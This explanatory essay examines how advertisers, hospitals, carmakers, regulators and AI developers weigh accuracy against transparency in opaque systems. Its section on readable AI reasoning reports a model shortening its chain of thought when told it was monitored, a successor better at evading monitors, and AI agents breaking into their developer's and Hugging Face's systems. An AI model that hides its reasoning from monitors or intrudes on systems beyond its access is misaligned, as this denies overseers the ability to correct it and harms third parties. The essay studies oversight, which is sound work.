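This is good evidence that showing a formula to members of the public with a few minutes to spend may not improve their decisions. It is weaker evidence about engineers and regulators, who can study a design for months. The researchers themselves could see from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms, so they knew what kind of apartment it would misprice. Finding that weakness in a black box would have taken more work. Transparency may therefore help the person who approves a system more than the person who uses it every day.

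### Do accuracy and transparency really conflict?

In some of these experiments, the more transparent system was always less accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that transparency must reduce accuracy. She argues that complicated and simple models usually perform about equally well when the data form a table of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past arrests.

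Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offenses, or has more than three past offenses.

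The long list of inputs has costs of its own. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, and the errors are independent, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

An algorithm found the three rules by searching for the best short list. In general, such a method looks for a model $f$ that minimizes

$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{size of } f$$

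where $\lambda$ is the price of complexity. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the method adds another rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. In the Florida case the search took less than a minute, but such problems can be very hard to solve. Many organizations also lack analysts who can build models like this. A transparent fixed rule may therefore need more design-time optimization than an opaque one.

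Rudin adds that transparency can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team find and fix errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a black box, which is useful evidence, although she has spent years building interpretable models and may favor them.

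Some bioethicists defend accurate black boxes in medicine because doctors often use treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before researchers worked out its mechanism, and it's still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could, on the theory that this would keep cancer from returning, and clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong. These bioethicists argue that evaluators should demand careful tests of accuracy on the exact task, and that a rule favoring simpler models would hurt patients whose illnesses those models miss.

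The two sides disagree about a pneumonia study by Rich Caruana and colleagues. Their most accurate model, a neural network, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. Using the model to decide who could go home would have endangered these patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. A defender of black boxes can reply that the prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for an untested decision. But somebody has to notice that the two uses differ, and a readable model makes that easier.

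The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of data. She accepts that deep learning greatly improved image analysis, though she thinks designers can build some transparency into those systems too. The medical defense matters most for images and for large, messy patient records.

A possible compromise is to use a black box and explain its outputs afterward. Rudin objects that if an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every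 medical AI that lacks explanations.

Whether there is a conflict determines how strong a taste for transparency has to be to affect the choice. Let $T$ be what transparency is worth to the evaluator, $V$ the value of one percentage point of accuracy, and $d$ the number of points that the transparent system gives up. The evaluator should choose the transparent system when

$$T > V d$$

Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, each error costs it $1,000, and transparency is worth $50,000 a year to it. One point of accuracy means 100 errors a year, so $V$ is $100,000. The hospital should choose a transparent system that is 0.2 points less accurate than the black box, because the extra errors cost $20,000 a year, but not one that is ten points less accurate, because those errors cost $1 million.

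When $d$ is close to zero, even a weak preference for transparency is enough to determine which design people choose. This was the case for Google's compiler engineers, whose evolved, readable rule performed about as well as the neural network. An evaluator who chose a slower controller she could read over the racing drone's network would give up real performance.

### Rivals, budgets, liability and repeated use

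For the same hospital, choosing Hunsicker's system A over system C would mean 2,000 more errors a year, at a cost of $2 million. It's hard to believe a third of hospital managers would accept these losses. The participants could accept them because nobody suffered from the errors and no other hospital was using system C.

None of these experiments gave participants a competitor, and competition can make the less accurate choice more expensive. Suppose one bank scores borrowers with an accurate but opaque model, and another uses a readable model that misses some bad risks. The people whom the first bank correctly rejects will apply to the second, which will approve some of them. The second bank then loses more money when the first bank's model improves, even though its own model hasn't changed.

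The experiments also set no budgets, even where products had prices. Nearly half of Berger and von Garrel's buyers accepted an offer in all ten rounds, which is easy to do with imaginary money. A real manager who pays more for explanations has to spend less on something else.

Liability could lead evaluators to favor transparent models or to avoid them. Doctors may find it easier to defend a decision in court if they can explain it, but a readable model also makes it easier for a patient's lawyer to point to the flaw. Opacity sometimes protects the people in charge. Nussberger and colleagues mention a Covid-19 vaccine program that put administrators ahead of frontline healthcare workers. The officials responsible blamed a very complex algorithm, but it was a fairly simple formula that somebody had written by hand. Rudin similarly notes that a company can profit from the secrecy of the risk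 score it sells, while the harm from a typing error falls on the prisoner who stays in jail because of it.

Evaluators can also come to trust a system through repeated use. If it handles $n$ similar and independent cases without a serious failure, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below $3/n$. After 3,000 cases, that is 0.1%. A hospital with such a record might stop caring how the system works, even if it would have refused to buy it on the first day. The record is weak evidence about cases unlike the past ones, which was Flint's worry about the sorting network. It can also lose its influence quickly if the system makes a mistake. Earlier research had found that people trust a model less once they have seen it err, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed the strangest apartments last.

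## How markets and regulators treat opaque systems

Outside experiments, advertisers, hospitals, carmakers and regulators have had to decide what to do about opaque systems that seemed to work better. One plausible rule is that evaluators penalize opacity when they bear the loss, cannot easily test the result or are bound by law, and otherwise mostly reward performance. This rule fits several of these cases, but not all.

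### Advertising that runs itself

Advertisers used to choose their own audiences, placements and bids. With Meta's Advantage+ or Google's Performance Max, an advertiser supplies a budget, some pictures and text, and a goal such as sales, and the platform decides the rest. Both companies keep the details secret, but the basic problem is to choose which openings $i$ to buy:

$$\max_{x_i \in \{0,1\}} \; \sum_i p_i\,x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i\,x_i \le B$$

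Here $p_i$ is the predicted chance that showing the ad leads to a sale, $c_i$ is the price of the opening and $B$ is the budget. A good approximate solution is to buy an opening whenever $p_i/c_i$ is above a threshold, and to keep adjusting the threshold so that the budget lasts. A system that does this is an embedded optimizer, and the advertiser can see very little of it.

Advertisers complain about the opacity of automated ad systems but keep spending on them. AdExchanger's *Advertisers Finally Win Key Transparency Concessions From Google’s Performance Max* reports that more than a million advertisers use Performance Max, and that many had asked for basic reports for nearly five years. According to the trade site PPC Land, spending through Meta's automated suite, Advantage+, passed an annual rate of $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is nearly a third of the $240 billion in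 ad revenue that The Brand Berries' *Meta To Earn $240bn From Advertising In 2026* forecasts for the company. An executive at the agency Hawke Media told Marketing Brew (2026) that Advantage+ takes 60% to 70% of the agency's Meta spending but tends to steer ads toward low-quality placements.

Some marketers think the loss of transparency in paid social advertising outweighs any gain in efficiency. The chief media officer of the drinks company Liquid Death argues this in EMARKETER's *As Meta touts cheaper results, marketers question paid social’s transparency*.

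The spending figures overstate how freely advertisers chose automation. Meta now makes Advantage+ the default for app, sales and leads campaigns (Patel, 2026, *ASC and AAC deprecation MAPI V25.0*). It has also weakened other controls, according to PPC Land. In January 2025 Meta removed an option to exclude certain audiences, saying that campaigns performed 22% better without it. In October 2025 it introduced a default that lets up to 5% of a budget go to each placement the advertiser has excluded. Competition also pushes advertisers to automate, because they bid against one another. If a competitor's automated campaign finds the most likely buyers first, a shop that still bids manually is left with less likely ones.

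Advertisers lose money when a campaign fails, but they often can't tell that it has failed. The platform reports how many buyers saw an ad, and this count includes people who would have bought anyway. The best check is to withhold ads from a random half of the audience. Suppose a small shop would normally make 100 sales in each half and the ads add 10%. It expects 110 sales against 100, but chance alone makes the difference vary by about $\sqrt{210} \approx 14$, so the shop learns almost nothing from the test. A large retailer with 100,000 sales in each half expects a difference of 10,000, with random variation of only about 460, so it can measure the effect.

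Google has since restored some visibility. Search Engine Land's *Google says Performance Max ‘intentionally’ doesn’t show channel-specific KPIs* reports that Google had earlier defended withholding results for each channel, such as YouTube or search, because they could mislead. This concern has some merit, since a search ad may get credit for a sale that an earlier video ad produced. But without those results, advertisers can't tell whether Google is using their ads to fill space that nobody else wants.

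In January 2025, Google announced that all advertisers would get campaign-level negative keywords, which keep an ad away from searches the advertiser names (Akabas, 2025, *Kick off 2025 with new Performance Max features*). Google later added reports on channels, search terms and individual ads. Digiday's *Google is slowly opening its black box* found marketers unconvinced that this was enough. Google already had a huge number of customers when it made these concessions, so the complaints seem to have influenced the product without stopping many people from buying it. Meta has mostly moved in the other direction, and EMARKETER's *Meta shifts campaign control from marketers to AI* describes a plan to end placement exclusions.

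### A sepsis alarm that hospitals did not test

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment helps. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Three years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published the first large outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in about 6,900 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total, and 843 of these, roughly one in eight, involved sepsis. The usual summary measure is the area under the curve, which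 is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. A coin flip would give 0.50. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

Much of the gap came from how each side defined success. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard by detecting signs that doctors are already worried. A later study of 77,000 patients, described by the University of Michigan (2024), pointed to the same problem. Epic objected, in correspondence with the Pew Charitable Trusts cited in *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, that the 2021 team had not calibrated the model to its own patients and had ignored two published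 studies of the product. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients.

Hospital managers chose Epic's sepsis model, while patients and overworked nurses bore most of the harm. The managers could have tested the model with their own records, which held both its scores and the patients' outcomes. A university hospital has analysts who can do this in a few months, but a small rural hospital may have none. Managers also had reasons not to test it too closely. The model came with software they already used, and regulators judge hospitals on sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* also describes incentives of up to $1 million for health systems that adopted Epic's algorithms. Epic told Becker's that one customer had cut sepsis deaths by 22% after adopting the model. Rival hospitals'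 choices probably had little influence on managers, because few patients pick a hospital for its sepsis software.

STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that some hospitals turned the alerts off after the criticism. In 2022 Epic released a new model. The old one was a logistic regression, which adds up a patient's measurements with fixed weights and converts the total into a risk. It was opaque to outsiders because Epic owned it, and its complexity contributed little. The new model combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret even for someone who has the file.

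The updated model also works better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both at four health systems. The new model's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. Between 13% and 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis, about twice the old model's share. All four systems had first tuned the new model to their own patients, so it may do worse elsewhere.

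Hospitals therefore penalized poor performance, and many accepted a more complicated model that performed better. They switched slowly, and in August 2025 more than 100 organizations still used the original, while 95 used the replacement. Testing has become more common, though. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 71% of hospitals with such models checked the accuracy of most or all of them in 2024, up from 63% a year earlier. Only 58% kept monitoring a model after installing it.

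### Cars without a readable planner

Self-driving software once contained an obvious embedded optimizer. At an engineering event in 2021, Tesla described a planner that tried about 2,500 possible maneuvers in 1.5 milliseconds, scored them for safety, comfort and progress, and refined the best one. In early 2024, Tesla began giving customers a version that replaced this planner with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips. According to Tesla's release notes, the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. XPeng and Li Auto in China made similar changes the same year, and the British company Wayve had pursued this "end-to-end" approach since its founding in 2017.

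Tesla's change made its software more opaque and, at least on the surface, removed a search. As with the racing drone, a learned fixed rule replaced a solver. Tesla's old planner searched, but an engineer could list the options it compared and inspect their scores, so a system can search without being opaque.

Readable code had helped regulators. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its software let them roll slowly through stop signs. An engineer had written that behavior as a feature, so Tesla could switch it off. Many human drivers roll through stop signs, so a network that learns from them may learn to do the same without anyone intending it. Tesla can change the training examples, but then it has to drive the car to find out whether the change worked.

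US law did little to discourage the switch. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal safety agency mostly acts afterward, through investigations and recalls. Tesla requires the driver to supervise, which puts much of the legal responsibility on the driver, while pedestrians and other motorists share the physical risk. Tesla can still be held liable, however, and in 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its older Autopilot system. Rivals clearly mattered too, since carmakers compete on how rarely the driver has to take over.

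Waymo runs robotaxis without drivers, so it can't blame one for a crash, and it has published far more safety evidence. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injuries, compared with the 78 and 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo took part in both studies, but an insurer like Swiss Re loses money if it underestimates claims.

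None of this requires anyone to understand the software. It does require a lot of driving. Americans suffer about 1.25 road deaths per 100 million miles. Under the $3/n$ rule from the previous section, a fleet would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.25 \times 10^{-8}} = 240 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it had a lower rate. Each major software update also weakens the older evidence. Waymo says it adds an onboard layer that checks the paths its main model proposes. Such a layer can reject a path that crosses a parked truck, but it has to rely on predictions about what a cyclist will do next.

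### When regulators accept test results

The US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI by mid-2025. It generally doesn't require a device's maker to explain how the model reaches each answer. The maker describes the data and the intended use, shows how well the device performs on suitable patients, and often only has to show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Under guidance the agency finalized in 2024, a maker can also get approval in advance for specified kinds of retraining if it says how it will test the new version.

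Opacity does put software that advises clinicians at a legal disadvantage, because a 2016 law exempts some of it from device regulation only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that lists the guideline it applied may qualify. The FDA eased its reading of this exemption in January 2026 but could not drop the condition, which is in the statute. The agency's 2022 guidance treated software that raises sepsis alarms as a device, yet in practice Epic's first sepsis model had reached hundreds of hospitals without clearance. STAT reports that a competing sepsis tool from Bayesian Health has since obtained clearance.

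Aviation regulators ask for more than test results, largely because testing alone would take too long. A company can test a scan-reading program on thousands of old scans whose diagnoses are known. But for a failure that could destroy an airliner, engineers usually aim for a rate below one in a billion flight hours. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or a century of flying for 10,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year.

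Aviation has traditionally filled the gap by making developers trace each piece of code to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network. The European regulator EASA published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists a crew or works alongside it. It asks developers to show that the training data covers the conditions in which the system will operate, that the network still works on data it has not seen, and that users get explanations they can act on. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates systems that finish learning before approval from ones that keep learning in service, and proposes to start with low-risk uses. Both agencies are trying to find a substitute for reading the code, and neither has opened flight controls to large networks. (ACAS X, the collision-avoidance table, got through partly because regulators could examine it in full.)

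Competition puts little pressure on aviation regulators to approve a system, because an airline's rivals can't fly it without approval either. Regulators also get much of the blame for a crash but little credit for fuel saved.

A lender can test an opaque model quite cheaply by checking which borrowers repay, and it keeps the profit if the model is better. But wrongful refusals harm applicants, who can't see the model. US law has therefore required lenders since the 1970s to tell rejected applicants the main specific reasons for the decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them from this requirement.

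With a traditional scorecard this is easy. Suppose an applicant needs 150 points:

| Factor | Points received | Most available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 70 | 40 |

She has 110 points, and the lender can list debt and a short history as the main reasons. A complicated model may have no table of points. If it rejects only people who have both high debt and a short history, changing either fact would reverse the decision, and different methods of explanation can give the two factors different weights. Lenders can still use such models by computing reasons afterward. The rule does restrict opacity by requiring reasons, but it doesn't require lenders to say how a listed factor lowered the score or to give applicants a readable model.

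### A proof that nobody has read

Checking can sometimes replace understanding almost completely. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he published before mastering the mathematics around it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof the next day.

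They did this without following the argument. A Lean proof breaks down into tiny steps, such as concluding that $a = c$ from $a = b$ and $b = c$. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from a permitted rule. Checking a step takes no insight, so a proof with billions of steps needs more computing time but no more intelligence. The result doesn't depend on how Claude found the proof.

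People still had to understand a few things. The communities' joint statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), lists four conditions. Experts had to confirm that the Lean version of the hypothesis matches what Riemann conjectured. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Two tools had to confirm that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one the experts had vetted, because a proof of a slightly different statement would not count. Finally, several checkers had to accept the proof.

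Using one program to check another is less circular than it can look. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean's kernel exists in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. Two of the checkers have also been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that an independent rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of that copy.

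Mathematicians still want to understand the proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was very likely correct but that no human understood it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, also requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians use proofs to learn why something is true and to find methods for other problems, and a computer check provides neither the explanation nor the methods. But anyone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the check.

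The same approach would rescue Flint's sorting network, the opaque sorter that he would not trust with anyone's life. A few lines of code can confirm that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before, and that the output contains the same numbers as the input. If the check fails, the program runs an ordinary sorting method instead. Let $g$ be what the network saves on each use, $k$ the cost of the check, $q$ the network's failure rate and $f$ the cost of the fallback. The network is worth using when

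$$g > k + q f$$

If it saves 5 milliseconds, takes 1 millisecond to check, and fails on 1% of lists, where the fallback takes 50 milliseconds, the right side is only 1.5 milliseconds. The right side no longer includes the large loss $L$ from an undetected failure, which dominated the engineer's inequality in the second section.

This works only if somebody can state exactly what a correct answer is and check the system's answer before anyone relies on it. A hospital can't check a sepsis alert until it sees whether the patient gets sick. An advertiser can check total sales but not whether each ad was a good purchase. No one can list everything an AI agent should not do while it works for hours on somebody's computer network.

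### Keeping AI reasoning readable

AI developers can partly remedy opacity by reading what a model writes while it works. Reasoning models produce a "chain of thought", a running text of intermediate steps, which a person or another model can scan for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called this a new and fragile opportunity. Its signatories included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

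Developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models by reading their chain of thought, because nobody designed models to be readable. Training could reward text that looks harmless, or a new architecture could move the reasoning out of the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes tracking legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

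The joint call was a weak commitment. It recommended that developers "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability" (quoted in Galetti, 2026, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*), so a company could follow the recommendation, find that the impact is bad, and still release the model.

That is close to what OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found the model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In one test, the model wrote a shorter chain of thought when told that someone was monitoring the text. Astra also performed better than its predecessor, scoring 72.6% against 65.7% on a computer-use benchmark and averaging about 40 minutes per task instead of 75, according to TechRadar's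 *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*.

Astra repeats some of its computation before it writes each piece of text, like the looped models in the section on head-to-head tests. Many people blamed this looping for the loss of readability, but Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping hides a chain of thought. OpenAI's training of the model could also be the cause, and the published test results alone don't show whether looping or training was responsible.

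OpenAI has kept one part of the bargain by measuring and disclosing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 25 pages on monitorability, including an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and tests of whether the model can evade a monitor. OpenAI also promised extra monitoring at launch. But it could have been more open with the institute. For a time, it asked the British testers to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

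OpenAI found that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

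OpenAI had recent evidence of the value of the written reasoning it stood to lose. In the summer of 2026, its agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, said the work would have been much harder without the agents' written reasoning. The damage from this kind of risk typically extends beyond the developer, as it did here. The developer gets the revenue from a more capable model, but customers, other firms and the public share the damage if it misbehaves unnoticed.

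Competition makes restraint costly even for a developer that takes the damage seriously. In an invented example, suppose four developers compete. Each one that switches to a less readable design takes $10 billion of business from the other three and adds $4 billion of expected damage, $1 billion to each of the four.

| Who switches | Result for a developer that switches | Result for one that does not |
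|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 |
| One developer | +$9 billion | −$4.3 billion |
| All four | −$4 billion | – |

Each developer does better by switching, whatever the others do, but all four end up worse off than if nobody had switched. A law could change these payoffs, as could a contract with customers who insist on readable reasoning, but a voluntary promise to consider the impact doesn't. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on legal grounds that making AI more capable must not reduce scrutiny of it, because systems that can't be monitored undermine accountability. The example may exaggerate the pressure to switch, since a developer known for hidden misbehavior could also lose customers.

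### Who can afford to refuse

The cases can now be compared with the rule.

| Evaluator | Could it test the result cheaply? | Who bore most of the loss? | Did rivals' choices matter? | Response to opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large advertisers | Yes | The advertiser | Yes | Complained and kept spending |
| Small advertisers | No | The advertiser | Yes | Kept spending |
| Hospitals | Yes, if they had analysts | Patients and staff | Little | Bought first and tested later |
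| Carmakers | Only for common crashes | Road users, and Waymo for its own fleet | Yes | Adopted opaque networks |
| FDA | Often | Patients | No | Accepts test results |
| Aviation regulators | No | Passengers | Little | Ask for more than test results |
| Lenders | Yes, for loans they make | Wrongly refused applicants | Yes | Give the reasons the law requires |
| AI developers | No, for hidden misbehavior | Largely outsiders | Yes | Measured the problem and released the model |

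Small advertisers are the clearest exception to the rule. They lose their own money and can't run a useful test, and under the rule either fact alone should lead them to avoid automated campaigns. Most seem to use them anyway, because two companies control much of the market and have made automation the easiest choice, leaving small advertisers with nowhere else to go.

AI developers can't easily test for hidden misbehavior either, and no law made OpenAI keep its model readable. The company responded to opacity only by adding monitors. Being unable to test a system seems to matter mainly when the evaluator will also be blamed if it fails, as an aviation regulator is. Hospitals, by contrast, could have tested the sepsis model, but for three years hardly any published a test, probably because someone else suffered when it failed.

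The legal part of the rule has the strongest support. Lenders that would be willing to use a black box still have to give reasons for their decisions, and airlines cannot pay to avoid certification. But the law has to cover the case and someone has to enforce it, and regulation did not stop the sepsis model. Laws also tend to require something narrower than understanding, such as a list of reasons or a set of test results.

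Survivorship bias probably makes evaluators look more tolerant of opacity here than they are, since a hospital that turned down an opaque product left no validation study. The cases also show attitudes to opacity, which is only loosely related to whether a system uses search. Advertisers accepted an optimizer they couldn't inspect, while Tesla replaced a fairly readable optimizer with a network that is harder to inspect.
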